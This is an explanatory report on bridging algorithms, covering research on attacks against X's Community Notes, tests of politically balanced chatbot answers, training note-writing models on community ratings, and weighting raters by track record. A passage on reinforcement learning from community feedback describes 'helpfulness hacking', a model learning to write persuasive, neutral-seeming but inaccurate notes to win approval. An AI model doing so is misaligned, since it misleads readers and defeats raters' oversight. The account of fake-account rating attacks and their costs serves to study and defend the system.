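In *Gaming Consensus*, published in July 2026, Selvam and colleagues measured this weakness in Community Notes. Four of the seven authors work on the program at X, and the team added a defense to the live system before publishing.

The researchers first simulated 100 accounts that tried to acquire chosen viewpoints through their ratings. The accounts ended up with viewpoint scores ranging from −0.4 to 0.4, which covers much of the range of real contributors. They then took real notes less than two weeks old, since X locks the status of older ones. For each note below the display threshold of 0.40, they estimated how many added ratings would lift its cross-group score above the threshold.

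The table gives the share of notes that fewer than ten ratings could push over the threshold.

| Notes with a cross-group score below | Accounts between −0.4 and 0.4 | Accounts between −1 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.05 (the "not helpful" line) | 0% | 0% |
| 0.13 (the lowest quarter) | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| 0.24 (the median) | 7.0% | 10.7% |
| 0.40 (the display threshold) | 27.2% | 31.6% |

The larger figures assume an attacker can obtain viewpoints as extreme as any real contributor's, which the simulated accounts didn't achieve. The smaller figures are therefore better supported, though not much lower.

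Most of the vulnerable notes were between the median and the threshold, so real raters had already given them considerable support. Some may have been accurate notes that just missed being displayed. Fewer than ten ratings could not raise any note that raters had clearly rejected above the threshold, so the attack works better for a plausible but misleading note than for an obviously bad one.

The analysis also found that a "not helpful" rating can raise a note's cross-group score. The score depends on the height, at viewpoint zero, of the line that the model fits to the ratings. If all the existing raters are on one side and like the note, a "not helpful" rating from someone even further out on that side can tilt the line so that it is higher at zero.

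Selvam and colleagues estimate that manipulating one note would cost $30.50. This covers ten accounts, each with a verified phone number at $3 a month, and ten ratings at five cents each, if a person paid California's minimum wage spends ten seconds on each rating. They assume that the necessary software is free, that costs rise in proportion to the number of accounts, and that the attacker loses nothing if X bans the accounts, because contributors are anonymous.

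A first attack would probably cost more than this estimate, which covers only one month of phone service even though accounts must be six months old before they can rate notes. Keeping ten numbers for six months would cost $180. The estimate also omits the work of building a rating history, which would add about $50 at the same wage if each of the ten accounts rated 100 notes, as in the simulation. The total of about $230 is still trivial for a political campaign or a company, and an attacker could reuse the accounts on other notes.

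### Asking raters the attacker did not choose

These results apply only to the core scoring model. Selvam and colleagues ran it on historical data and changed nothing on the live platform. The simulated attacks didn't have to get past several safeguards that X uses:

- X looks for accounts that repeatedly rate the same notes in similar ways, and can discard their ratings.
- It recalculates scores without the most active 0.1% of raters, and asks for more ratings if a note then does badly.
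- A note needs at least four "helpful" ratings from each side of the viewpoint scale.
- The threshold rises to 0.50 if many raters report a specific fault, such as missing or unreliable sources.

The third safeguard adds little against this attack, because the false accounts already pose as members of both sides. The first is more of an obstacle, especially if an attacker uses the same accounts on one note after another. The simulation also assumed that nobody else would react. In practice, a published note attracts new ratings, and a bad one may soon disappear.

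The team added a defense based on ratings of notes that attackers don't get to choose. Contributors can still rate any note, but X also asks some of them to rate particular notes, through notifications and a feed called "Needs Your Help". It then calculates a second score from only the requested ratings. If the two scores differ too much, X doesn't display the note.

Sampling raises the cost of an attack because the attacker can't know which accounts X will ask. Suppose X asks a random 1% of contributors about a note. Someone with ten accounts would probably have none in the sample. To get ten accounts into it, they would need about 1,000, which would raise the estimated cost from $30.50 to about $3,000. AI developers already have this kind of protection if they assign answers to paid raters at random, but not if they rely on voluntary clicks.

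The paper doesn't measure how often the new check stops an attack or wrongly withholds a good note. The contributors who respond to a request are partly self-selected, and a small sample makes the second score less precise. Most importantly, the check can't restore a note that hostile raters have kept below the threshold, because it can only prevent notes from appearing.

### How a few objections can block a note

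The display threshold is high compared with the scores that notes can achieve. In X's data, the overall mean and the average rater's leniency are both about 0.17. For a note with an average number of ratings, divided evenly between two opposed sides of average leniency, the cross-group score is approximately

(average rating − 0.17 − 0.17) / 1.15.

The 1.15 comes from the penalty of 0.15 on cross-group scores. If everyone rates the note "helpful", the average rating is 1 and the note scores 0.57. To reach 0.40, it needs an average rating of 0.80. A fifth of the raters can therefore keep the note hidden by rating it "not helpful", even if everyone else on both sides approves. If all the objectors belong to one side, they need to be only 40% of that side.

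Fewer objectors are needed to block a note when one side has supplied most of the ratings. Suppose 90 raters have a viewpoint score of −1 and ten have a score of +1. If all 100 approve, the note scores 0.47, and X can display it. If three of the 90 object, the score falls only to 0.46, but if three of the ten object, it falls to 0.37, and the note stays hidden even though 97% of raters found it helpful. These figures assume the raters' own scores stay fixed. The three have so much influence because their ratings are a large share of the model's data on what their side thinks.

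Attackers can also use this against notes already on display. Selvam and colleagues found that a few hostile ratings would lower the scores of many displayed notes below 0.40. X makes this slightly harder by sometimes letting a note stay up until its score falls below 0.39.

People have openly tried to organize such vetoes. Columbia Journalism Review's *As tech companies further embrace community notes* describes a note that reached helpful status about three hours after a contributor proposed it. Shadow of Ezra, the account whose post it corrected, then asked the more than 160,000 subscribers of its Telegram channel to vote the note down. The note lost its status about a day later. The timing suggests that the appeal worked but doesn't prove it, since 30% of displayed notes eventually disappear. Researchers found at least 20 other such appeals by the same channel and one other.

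*Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* investigates why so many notes disappear after first being shown. It compares ratings from the four hours before and after a note first appeared. The number of ratings rose by 90% for notes that later disappeared, but by only 17% for notes that lasted. Most of the new ratings were favorable. However, raters who had usually disagreed with the note's writer became more negative, especially about the notes that later disappeared. These raters supplied only 8% of the ratings in those eight hours.

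When the researchers reran the algorithm without the opposed raters' ratings, the scores of the notes that had disappeared rose the most. They conclude that these raters contributed substantially to the disappearances. The test is not decisive, because removing the most critical ratings will usually raise a score. It also can't show whether the critics were partisan, coordinated or right, and the researchers acknowledge that their data can't separate honest disagreement from manipulation. This distinction matters because bridging relies on these raters to object when a note appeals to only one side.

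A few very active contributors can also affect many notes without coordinating. Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes*, reran X's code without the ten raters, out of about 1.3 million, who had submitted the most ratings. About 3% of displayed notes (4,587 of 152,565) lost that status, and another 7,768 notes were no longer labeled "not helpful". The researchers allowed every note's status to change, whereas X locks it after two weeks, so the effect on the live site would probably be smaller.

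Bridging doesn't stop individuals from gaining influence by rating more often. This experiment doesn't imply that the ten people did anything wrong, since the 4,587 notes that needed their ratings to qualify may have deserved to. But Nudo and colleagues report that the most active tenth of raters were more politically one-sided than the rest, and they suggest limiting how much any one person can contribute.

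### A simulation of dishonest raters

In *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran X's published algorithm on simulated notes and raters, because nobody knows for certain which notes on the real platform deserve to appear or which raters are dishonest. They gave each of 20,000 notes a true helpfulness and viewpoint, and each of 10,750 raters a true leniency and viewpoint. The simulated raters produced about 1.8 million ratings, roughly 92 per note. The researchers called a note helpful if its true scores met X's thresholds for display.

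The algorithm made many mistakes even when every rater was honest. Truong and colleagues report that it left more than 40% of the helpful notes unpublished, though elsewhere in the paper they give 30–40% for the most favorable conditions. When raters differed greatly in leniency, it missed more than 80%. Sparse ratings seem to be a major cause. In a smaller test where 2,000 raters each rated all 2,000 notes, the algorithm missed only 1.3% of the helpful ones, although the notes also varied less in helpfulness.

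The researchers then added raters who gave low ratings to helpful notes and rated all other notes honestly. Once about 12% of raters did this consistently, even without coordinating, the algorithm published none of the helpful notes. In another test, dishonest raters attacked only the helpful notes that leaned to one side. When they made up about 20% of raters, X's algorithm suppressed every helpful note on that side, while notes on the other side were unaffected.

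A one-fifth share of objectors also kept a note hidden in the calculation above. Attackers need fewer people when the honest raters are already divided. Suppressing 90% of the targeted notes took between 5% and 19% of raters, depending on how polarized the honest raters were and which notes they chose to rate.

X filters out raters as unreliable if they match fewer than two thirds of the verdicts. The filter worked well when dishonest raters were rare, but failed when there were enough of them to change the verdicts.

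Suppose an honest rater and a dishonest one rate the same 50 notes, of which 20 are good and 30 are bad. The honest rater judges every note correctly, and the dishonest rater calls them all "not helpful".

| | Verdicts matched by the honest rater | Verdicts matched by the dishonest rater |
|---|---|---|
| All verdicts are correct | 50 of 50 (kept) | 30 of 50 (removed) |
| Attackers have turned the good notes' verdicts to "not helpful" | 30 of 50 (removed) | 50 of 50 (kept) |

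After the attack succeeds, the filter protects the attackers and removes the people who disagree with them. It could also make mistakes before then. When raters attacked only one side's notes, most of the people it removed were honest, even when it caught many of the attackers. Judging contributors by their agreement with the outcome may also discourage dissent. Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing the Auditors*, found that minority raters moved toward the majority after X tied contributors' privileges to that agreement.

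These percentages don't estimate how many people it would take to disable Community Notes. An attacker who cares about only one note needs a large share of that note's raters, not of all contributors. In the simulation, 12% of an average note's ratings is about 11, while 12% of the 1.15 million raters in the researchers' data would be about 138,000 people or accounts. The simulated attackers were also spread across notes at random, but real attackers can choose their targets.

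Other assumptions make the simulated attack stronger than a real one might be. The dishonest raters always know which notes are truly helpful, and in the most damaging versions they act on that knowledge every time. The simulation tests the core scoring model and the two-thirds filter, but a live attack would also face X's checks for accounts that rate in similar ways.

The error rates for honest raters are also uncertain. The researchers chose settings that reproduce the real proportions of "helpful", "somewhat helpful" and "not helpful" ratings, but many combinations of leniency and polarization would do so. A strict cutoff also makes some small errors look serious, because a note with a true score of 0.39 counts as unhelpful and one with 0.41 as helpful. Without dishonest raters, the published notes were on average only about 1% less helpful than an ideal selection. The simulation is therefore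 better evidence that the filter can collapse than of how many good notes X fails to display.

### Whom a veto protects

Blocking power can legitimately protect a minority from false claims. Suppose a large majority supports a note that falsely accuses a small religious group of fraud. If the algorithm places the group's members and their allies on one side of the main disagreement, a few of them can stop the note from appearing. Under majority voting, the note would appear however strong their evidence against it was.

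The same power can silence a minority that is right, as probably happened to corrections of the Los Angeles election rumor. *Community Moderation and the New Epistemology of Fact Checking on Social Media* (2025) warns that X's requirement can suppress fact-checks on politically sensitive claims even when the evidence is clear.

The pattern of published notes fits this concern. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Algorithmic resolution of crowd-sourced moderation on X in polarized settings across countries*, found that X displayed 6.0% of notes about presidential candidates and parties in the United States and 5.5% of those about the Israeli–Palestinian conflict, compared with 39% of notes about scams. Prominent partisans' posts rarely had a note displayed, even when contributors had proposed one. The share was 3% for Elon Musk's posts and below 0.1% for those of Kamala Harris's campaign.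 As with the election notes, some of the rejected notes may have been poor.

Good evidence may help a note overcome partisan opposition. In the United States, 21.3% of notes that cited professional fact-checkers reached helpful status, compared with 15.2% of all notes. The rate was 26.9% for notes with such citations whose authors the model placed on the right. The citations may not be the cause, because people who look for professional sources may also write better notes or choose easier claims.

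Bridging lets a group of people who share a viewpoint veto an answer, whether or not they have any expertise. In the original dose example, neither answer would pass X's threshold, because enough people in group 2 object to A and enough in group 1 object to B. This blocks the wrong dose, but mainly because the two groups have different tastes.

Now suppose the other 90 raters all approve of A, and only the ten pharmacists reject it. Six are in group 1 and four are in group 2, so A has 90% support in both groups. The same calculation as before gives A a cross-group score of about 0.48, well above the threshold. The pharmacists could block A only if they made up about a fifth of the raters, or if they were concentrated in a group that supplied few of the ratings.

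## Bridging applied to AI answers

When raters disagree about a Community Note, X can leave the post without one. A chatbot has to answer the user, so a bridging rule for AI answers must choose the best answer available, even if neither side likes any of them much. But developers can also have the model generate more answers. In the dose example, the raters didn't see a warm answer with the correct dose, which might have pleased both groups.

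Most requests to a chatbot are not political. If two political groups judge recipes or spreadsheet formulas the same way, bridging gives the same result as counting votes. For example, if 60% of the raters on each side prefer flattering answers, those answers still win. Bridging restrains a majority only if its members are concentrated on one side of the axis the rule uses.

One model also serves everybody. A developer could let it give each user the answer that user's side prefers, but in the main research on bridging AI answers, the goal is a single answer that both sides can accept.

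### A definition of political neutrality

Stray (2025), in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, proposed that an AI model asked a controversial question should give the answer that all sides approve of equally and as much as possible. He called this maximum equal approval and modeled it on Wikipedia's policy of describing disputes so that each party finds its view fairly presented. In May 2026, *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, by Stray, Yang and colleagues, made the definition precise and tested it.

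Let s₁(x, y) be the first side's approval of answer y to question x, and s₂(x, y) the second side's. The rule discards any answer that could be replaced by one that raises one side's approval without lowering the other's. The answers that survive form the Pareto frontier, P(x). The neutral answer is then

y* = the answer y in P(x) with the smallest |s₁(x, y) − s₂(x, y)|.

Without the frontier, an answer that 20% of each side approved would count as perfectly balanced, even if 60% of each side approved another answer.

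How the developer measures balance can decide the result when there are only a few answers. In theory, if answers can vary smoothly and some favor each side, exactly one point on the frontier has equal approval from both groups, and any sensible measure selects it. But in the dose example each rater chose one of two answers, so both answers have the same gap of 46 percentage points between the groups, and the formula produces a tie. If the developer instead maximizes the lower of the two groups' approval rates, the wrong dose wins, as it did under the simplest version of bridging.

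### Testing 1,600 answers on 20 issues

Stray and colleagues chose 20 American policy disputes: abortion, affirmative action, birthright citizenship, carbon taxes, child labor, the death penalty, deportation, diversity programs, the Electoral College, gun control, hate speech, healthcare, labor unions, the minimum wage, police funding, school vouchers, student debt, taxes on the wealthy, transgender athletes and universal basic income. For each issue they collected ten questions, ranging from strongly in favor of the policy to strongly against it. Nearly all the questions were adapted from Reddit posts.

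Each question received eight answers of about 150 words. Five were the default answers of Claude Opus 4.6, Llama Maverick, GPT 5.4, Grok 4.1 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview, with any reasoning mode turned off. GPT 5.4 also wrote the other three, two that each argued one side's case and a balanced answer that condensed both arguments into paragraphs of equal length.

The researchers recruited 7,434 people in the United States through Prolific, a site for paid survey participants. They aimed for 45% conservatives, 40% liberals and 15% moderates, and raised the payment from $2.25 to $3 when conservatives proved harder to find. Participants stated their own position on four issues. For each issue, they rated one answer by responding to seven statements about it, without knowing which model had written the answer. This produced 208,152 ratings.

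The main measure was agreement with "I approve of this AI response", scored from 0 ("strongly disagree") to 1 ("strongly agree"), with 0.75 meaning "agree". The table's last column gives the share of issues on which each type of answer best met the definition of neutrality.

| Answer | Approval, conservative side | Approval, liberal side | Most neutral answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | 60% of issues |
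| Claude, default | 0.64 | 0.70 | 10% |
| Gemini, default | 0.62 | 0.69 | 15% |
| GPT, default | 0.60 | 0.72 | 15% |
| Llama, default | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0% |
| Grok, default | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0% |
| GPT, conservative argument | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0% |
| GPT, liberal argument | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0% |

On every issue, at least one type of answer scored above 0.60 with both sides, even though the two sides disagreed sharply about the policies themselves. A score of 0.60 indicates moderate approval, between "neither agree nor disagree" and "agree".

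Four of the five models gave default answers that pleased liberals more than conservatives, and GPT's had the widest gap. Grok's answers looked balanced on average only because their leans canceled out. They pleased liberals more on abortion and universal basic income, and conservatives more on deportation and taxing the wealthy. They were also seldom on the frontier, since some other answer usually pleased both sides at least as well.

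Participants' approval was less than 10% lower on average for the balanced answer than for an argument for their own side. The drop was much larger on some issues, reaching 26% for conservatives on abortion and 14% for liberals on police funding. Stray and colleagues attribute these drops to people who disapproved of including the other side at all.

The real drawback may be larger, because participants were judging answers to other people's questions. That removes one source of flattery, but people who ask their own angry questions may want agreement more than survey participants do. Answers to politically charged questions already scored lower than answers to neutral ones. The results are also more reliable for types of answer than for single answers, because about 186 people rated each type on each issue, while about 19 rated each answer.

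### Asking people which side they are on

Community Notes infers each rater's viewpoint from past ratings and uses one axis for every subject. Stray and colleagues instead asked participants where they stood on each issue. Their data supports that choice, because positions on labor unions and the death penalty were only weakly related to the main liberal–conservative axis, and most participants took the liberal side on some of their four issues and the conservative side on others.

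Asking raters their viewpoint also works for new raters, who have no history to infer it from. But it makes lying easier, because someone in a survey can just claim to be on the other side, while an attacker on Community Notes has to build a false record of disagreement. The method therefore suits recruited raters better than a public website.

The two formulas can also choose different answers. Suppose one answer has approval of 0.90 on one side and 0.60 on the other, while a second has 0.65 on both. The simplified Community Notes calculation, which takes support at the midpoint, scores the first answer higher, at 0.75 to 0.65. Maximum equal approval selects the second, which has 0.25 less approval on one side and 0.05 more on the other. Developers who find that loss too large could use another measure of balance. Stray and colleagues mention making approval proportional to the size of each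 side, though this would restore some of the larger side's advantage.

### Earlier trials with AI guidelines

Before anyone tested bridging on AI answers, several teams used cross-group support to choose the rules a model should follow. OpenAI funded one such project, Aligned, in which the team Energize.AI developed guidelines with live public participation and "a 'community notes' algorithm". Another team in the same grant program, Collective Dialogues, kept finding a small group who felt strongly that AI assistants should never refuse certain questions. According to OpenAI, majority voting produced outcomes that this group strongly disagreed with. Both teams looked for policies with strong support across polarized groups.

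Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project used bridging to train a model. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes how 1,002 American adults proposed principles for a chatbot and voted on one another's proposals. Software sorted the participants into two groups by their votes. Each principle's score was the estimated share of the first group that agreed with it, multiplied by the estimated share of the second group that did.

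The lowest qualifying score was 0.723, which corresponds to about 85% agreement in both groups, or 95% in one and 76% in the other. The team set that cutoff to get 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's existing list of principles. The model trained on the public's principles showed less social bias than one trained on Anthropic's list, and performed equally well on tests of language and mathematics.

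Under this process, a principle with 100% support in a large group and 70% in a small one would have failed, so *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) oversimplifies when it calls the process "a kind of rule by the majority". But the software identified groups by their voting patterns, so the rule protected only people whose votes formed a pattern large enough to detect.

### Training a model on community ratings

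Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, proposed using cross-group support as a training reward. They call the method reinforcement learning from community feedback. Several of them work on Community Notes, and their plan is for AI models to write notes while only people rate them:

1. An AI model proposes notes, which compete with notes written by people.
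2. Contributors rate all the notes, and the bridging algorithm decides which ones to display.
3. A reward model learns from these ratings to predict how different kinds of contributors would rate a new note.
4. Developers combine the predictions into an expected cross-group score and train the writing model to raise it.
5. The improved model proposes more notes, and contributors rate those too.

Training on users' reactions rewards answers that please the people who click. A bridging reward would instead require predicted approval from people who usually disagree. It would still reward predicted approval rather than accuracy, and Li and colleagues warn of "helpfulness hacking", in which a model learns to write notes that are persuasive and seem neutral but are inaccurate. A stronger model could also assemble convincing evidence for a false claim, making the error harder for raters to notice.

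They name three other risks. Notes could converge on a bland, "optimally inoffensive" style, human writers could lose interest, and the volume of notes could overwhelm the raters. To counter blandness, they suggest rewarding notes that try a new style or line of research. To help raters find errors, they suggest having one AI model argue against a note while another defends it.

Li and Bakker (2026) ran the first field test, described in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, using a note writer built from existing models without the training. From November 2025 to January 2026, it wrote 1,614 notes on X, which they compared with 1,332 notes by people on the same set of posts. On a scale from 0 to 1, neutral and left-leaning raters scored the AI notes about 0.10 higher, but right-leaning raters, one of the two sides that bridging is supposed to bring together, scored them only about 0.01 higher.

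X displayed 13% of the AI notes and 18% of the human notes. Timing explains at least part of that difference, because the AI writer could act only after users had flagged a post, and its notes collected fewer ratings. When Li and Bakker kept only raters who had judged every note on a post, the AI notes had slightly higher cross-group scores, 0.21 versus 0.18. Critics of the AI notes were more likely than critics of the human notes to call them unnecessary, often because the model had corrected a joke or an opinion.

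X's system comes closer to the proposal. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) describes the Community Writer, which uses a version of Grok trained on Community Notes data. In June 2026 it wrote 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those X displayed, and its notes received 22% of contributors' ratings. Raters have not been overwhelmed so far, partly because the system filters its own work. One model predicts whether a draft will reach helpful status, and another deletes notes that seem likely to fail, sometimes after only three ratings.

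These figures don't show whether the training works. Miller and colleagues describe it only in general terms, as using information about what people had found helpful, and they evaluate the whole system instead of the trained writer alone. They also measure success by approval, so a note that fooled raters on both sides would count as a success. The results therefore can't rule out helpfulness hacking.

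The filters may also strengthen the veto that either side holds over a true but divisive correction. In the largest stream of posts, the system submitted a note for only 12% of the posts on which it had drafted one. Some of the unsubmitted drafts had poor sources or repeated earlier mistakes. But a filter that predicts approval could also stop an accurate note about a disputed election before anyone rates it. People can still write such notes themselves, and 30% of the posts with a displayed note in June had no AI proposal.

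X now writes many of the notes and also runs the algorithm that scores them. DiResta (2026) says in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* that X operates all six of the AI writers that dominate the program. Miller and colleagues reply that the Community Writer uses the same public interface and faces the same limits as outside writers, and that human raters still decide which notes appear.

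### When both sides are wrong

Rewriting answers can let a few experts decide the outcome, which they couldn't do in the original dose vote. Suppose the developer produces two warm, clear answers that differ only in the dose, and raters may approve of both. If the 90 raters who aren't pharmacists can't tell which dose is correct and approve of both answers, while the ten pharmacists approve of only the correct one, the correct answer has 100% approval in each group and the wrong one has 90%. The wrong answer then drops off the frontier.

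That works only while the other 90 raters are indifferent between the two answers. Suppose 15 of them, nine in group 1 and six in group 2, approve only the wrong dose because it is more convenient. Approval of the correct answer then falls to 85% in both groups, while approval of the wrong one stays at 90%. Each answer has the same approval rate in both groups, so the rule selects the wrong dose because its rate is higher.

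Stray and colleagues designed their rule for disputes over values. For example, they asked participants whether they favored carbon taxes, not whether the climate is changing. They expect the rule to encourage accuracy as well, because people would object to misleading arguments and withdraw their approval, but they leave this to future research. As with fact-checking notes, this gives little assurance that a medication dose in an answer is correct, because neither side has anything to gain from checking it.

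Another possible defense is to treat the experts as a side of their own. Stray would include a position if many people hold it or if it has serious consequences for many people. In his example, an AI model needn't mention the flat-earth view to most users, but it might give a believer the best arguments for and against it. Stray and colleagues suggest a more exact rule, under which a group with similar views is included if it makes up at least 1/k of the population, where k is the number of sides. Ten pharmacists among 100 raters would qualify only if k were ten or more, but Stray thinks the practical limit may be as low as three to five. The rule also depends on how many people hold a view, regardless of what they know.

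### Answers that offend nobody

Bridging may favor answers that say little. If raters on both sides dislike being contradicted, "it depends, so ask a professional" could win more balanced approval than an answer that gives the correct dose. One precedent is the Fairness Doctrine, which from 1949 required American broadcasters to cover controversial issues and present contrasting views. *AI's Political Architecture* notes that many people believe it led broadcasters to avoid such issues altogether.

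The 2026 experiment partly supports the defenders. Participants strongly disliked only 4% of the balanced answers, compared with 7% of the default answers and 14% of the one-sided ones. The definition also penalizes evasion that people disapprove of, because a refusal that neither side likes won't be on the frontier.

But participants' comments point to some drawbacks of balanced answers. Among people who strongly disliked an answer, 20% of those who read a balanced one found it unclear, compared with 10% of those who read a default one. Complaints about generic replies and false balance were also somewhat more common. One participant wrote about school vouchers that "there are not two sides of this coin". The experiment tested answers from a fixed template, whereas a model trained for many rounds to maximize balanced approval could become much blander, as Li and colleagues fear could happen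 with notes.

Other critics object to equal treatment itself. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that true political neutrality is neither feasible nor always desirable. One reason to doubt its value is that treating unequal groups alike can preserve an imbalance of power. Stray and colleagues reply that equal approval gives a small group as much weight as a large one, which already helps many groups with little power. They add that openly favoring one side would drive the other away from a shared source of information, and that people often disagree about which side is more powerful. They claim only that the public needs some AI models that people on all sides trust, not that every model should be neutral.

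### Groups that cut across both sides

Suppose 5% of the raters on each side are blind and use screen readers, and an answer puts the essential information in a diagram. If everyone else approves, the answer scores 95% on both sides. Under the rule, this counts as almost perfect agreement, though the answer is useless to every blind rater. The same would happen with an idiom that confuses people still learning English.

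The trial with Anthropic's principles had this weakness. If 14% of each group had opposed a principle because of a shared disability, it would still have scored about 0.74 and passed. Huang and colleagues also couldn't balance their sample by race, because the survey company's tools didn't track it. They excluded people unfamiliar with generative AI, after a pilot without that filter produced poor data.

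Defenders can answer that maximum equal approval isn't limited to political divisions. Stray and colleagues define the sides separately for each issue, and a developer could treat blind and sighted users as the two sides when testing how an answer is laid out. But someone must first realize that the division matters and recruit enough people from the smaller group. In their experiment, Stray and colleagues found that age, sex and ethnicity had little effect on approval after accounting for people's positions, but their analysis didn't include disability or language.

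Treating blind users as one of the two sides would give five people in 100 as much weight as the other 95. That is reasonable for judging whether they can read an answer at all, but if the developer used the same two sides to judge style, those five could set the tone of answers for everyone.

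## Weighting raters by their track record

Majority voting gives the pharmacists ten votes in 100, and bridging averages their votes with those of people who can't recognize the error. Reputation weighting can give the pharmacists more influence if something in their past distinguishes them from other raters. Developers can measure a rater's accuracy on gold questions, whose correct answers are already known, or the rater's agreement with others. They can also rely on endorsement, either other people's opinion of the rater or a credential such as a pharmacist's license. The choice matters because a rater can score well on one measure and badly on another.

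### The best weights when accuracy is known

Suppose a question has two possible answers, each equally likely to be correct before anyone votes, and raters make their mistakes independently. If a rater is right with probability p, the best weight for that rater's vote is

weight = ln(p / (1 − p)),

the natural logarithm of the odds that the rater is right. Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, credit this result to Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush, who published it in 1982. No other way of combining the votes has a lower chance of error.

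The formula follows from how much each vote should change our minds. If a rater is right 90% of the time, their vote for B is nine times as likely when B is correct as when A is. For independent raters these ratios multiply, so their logarithms add, and the answer with the larger total is more likely to be correct. A rater who is right half the time gets a weight of zero, and one who is usually wrong gets a negative weight, so their vote for A counts as evidence for B.

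In the dose example, suppose the pharmacists are right 90% of the time on medical questions and the other raters 55% of the time. Each pharmacist then gets a weight of 2.20 and everyone else gets 0.20:

- B: 10 × 2.20 + 25 × 0.20 = 27
- A: 65 × 0.20 = 13.

The correct answer, B, wins easily, and the weights don't have to be exact. B wins whenever a pharmacist's vote counts for more than four times as much as another rater's, since at exactly four times the two answers tie (10 × 4 + 25 = 65). If the others are right 55% of the time, the pharmacists need to be right only about 70% of the time to earn that weight. *On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (2021) similarly finds that, for voters in general, weights that roughly track competence can lead almost any mostly incompetent group to the correct answer, even if the weights contain random errors.

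The assumption of independence is harder to satisfy. Taken literally, a lead of 14 means the odds in favor of B are more than a million to one. But if B is right and the other 90 raters each had an independent 55% chance of being right, about 50 of them should have chosen B, and only 25 did. The 65 who chose A probably share a mistake, but the formula still counts each of their votes in full. If the 90 raters were right 65% of the time instead of 55%, each of their votes would weigh 0.62, and A would win by 40 to 37.

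### Measuring accuracy with gold questions

A developer has to estimate each rater's true accuracy, and short records are misleading. On five gold questions, about six of the ten pharmacists would get everything right, but four or five of the other 90 raters would too, by luck. The formula would give everyone with a perfect score infinite weight, because an estimated accuracy of 100% makes 1 − p zero.

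Berend and Kontorovich describe a remedy that starts each rater with a small imaginary record of α right answers and β wrong ones:

weight = ln((α + right answers) / (β + wrong answers)).

With α and β both set to 1, a rater who is right five times out of five has a weight of 1.79, and one who is right 50 times out of 50 has a weight of 3.93. A cruder weight is the estimated accuracy minus one half. That would give a pharmacist 0.40 and another rater 0.05, a ratio of eight to one, so B would still win.

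The researchers simulated committees of five raters with randomly chosen accuracies. The formula with the imaginary record did best throughout, partly because its α and β matched the distribution the researchers had used to generate the accuracies. Without the imaginary record, the log-odds formula needed about 60 test questions per rater before it beat the cruder rule.

Raters are harder to test when they are rating AI answers. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) points out that training mixes the work of many raters and evaluations use dozens of measures, so a developer can't easily judge raters by the quality of the finished model. Many comparisons also have no correct answer. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) recommends gold questions that have nearly certain answers and look like ordinary questions. A question on which careful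 raters would split evenly can't distinguish them from people who are guessing. Raters who can spot the gold questions may take care only on those.

They used a reward model to select the questions, taking the comparisons where its prediction was furthest from 50%. In most of the six datasets they examined, the model's prediction matched the human label on more than 90% of the tenth of comparisons with the most confident predictions. They then tested the method on 90 paid raters. Some saw these realistic gold questions, and others saw questions with an explicit instruction, such as to select the first option. Passing the realistic questions better predicted a rater's accuracy on the rest of the task.

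This tests whether raters are careful, not whether they have rare knowledge. In one version of the researchers' model, a committed rater chooses each answer with an ideal probability, while a careless one flips a coin. That version doesn't account for a rater who knows more than other careful people do. A reward model trained on past ratings might also predict with high confidence that people prefer the warm answer with the wrong dose. If that comparison became a gold question, the pharmacists would fail it. Liu and colleagues suggest that human experts could screen the candidate questions, which would help if one of the experts knew the correct dose.

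Expert labels take a long time to produce. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a project in which two experts met weekly for six months to settle how to label tutoring transcripts. As an alternative, the researchers had six AI models label 6,595 utterances using an early version of the instructions. Experts then labeled some of the cases on which the models disagreed most and explained their reasoning, and another model used their explanations to improve the instructions.

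AI models matched the experts' agreed labels 64.9% of the time with the new instructions and 57.8% of the time with the instructions from the six-month process. This approach makes efficient use of experts who already know the task, but a pharmacist would never see a wrong dose that all six models accepted.

### When reputation means agreement

Agreement with other raters is much easier to measure, since nobody has to know the correct answers. But ranking raters by it can put experts below everyone else.

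Suppose our 100 raters answer ten medical questions. Seven are straightforward, and the other three, like the dose question, have a pleasant wrong answer that misleads most people. The pharmacists are right 90% of the time on both types. Everyone else is right 70% of the time on the straightforward questions and 30% on the misleading ones. The majority then gets the seven straightforward questions right and the three misleading ones wrong.

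| | Correct answers | Agreement with the majority | Weight based on correct answers | Weight based on agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacists | 90% | 66% | 2.20 | 0.66 |
| Other raters | 58% | 70% | 0.32 | 0.85 |

B wins the dose vote by 30 to 21 when weights are based on correct answers, but A wins by 55 to 28 when they are based on agreement. Weighting by agreement gives the pharmacists less influence than anyone else because they were right when most people were wrong. Community Notes' filter on unreliable raters has the same weakness (see "How agreement between groups can be faked or blocked").

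Asking people whom they trust doesn't necessarily avoid the problem. In the model from *Towards Group Learning* (2022), judges assign weights to experts, and each judge estimates an expert's competence from how often the two expect to agree. If a judge is right 55% of the time and makes mistakes independently of everyone else, the judge will agree with a pharmacist 54% of the time and with another 55% rater 50.5% of the time. That small difference is enough for the log-odds formula to give the pharmacist about eight times the other rater's weight.

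On the misleading questions, however, a judge who is right only 30% of the time agrees with a pharmacist 34% of the time, so the pharmacist's weight becomes negative. Endorsement can therefore identify experts on subjects where the endorsers are usually right, but it fails on subjects where most people are mistaken, and a developer needs experts most on those subjects.

### The Dawid–Skene method

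The best-known way to estimate accuracy without gold questions comes from the statisticians A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene, who published it in 1979. It estimates the correct answers and the raters' accuracy together:

1. Guess the correct answer to each question, usually by taking the majority's choice.
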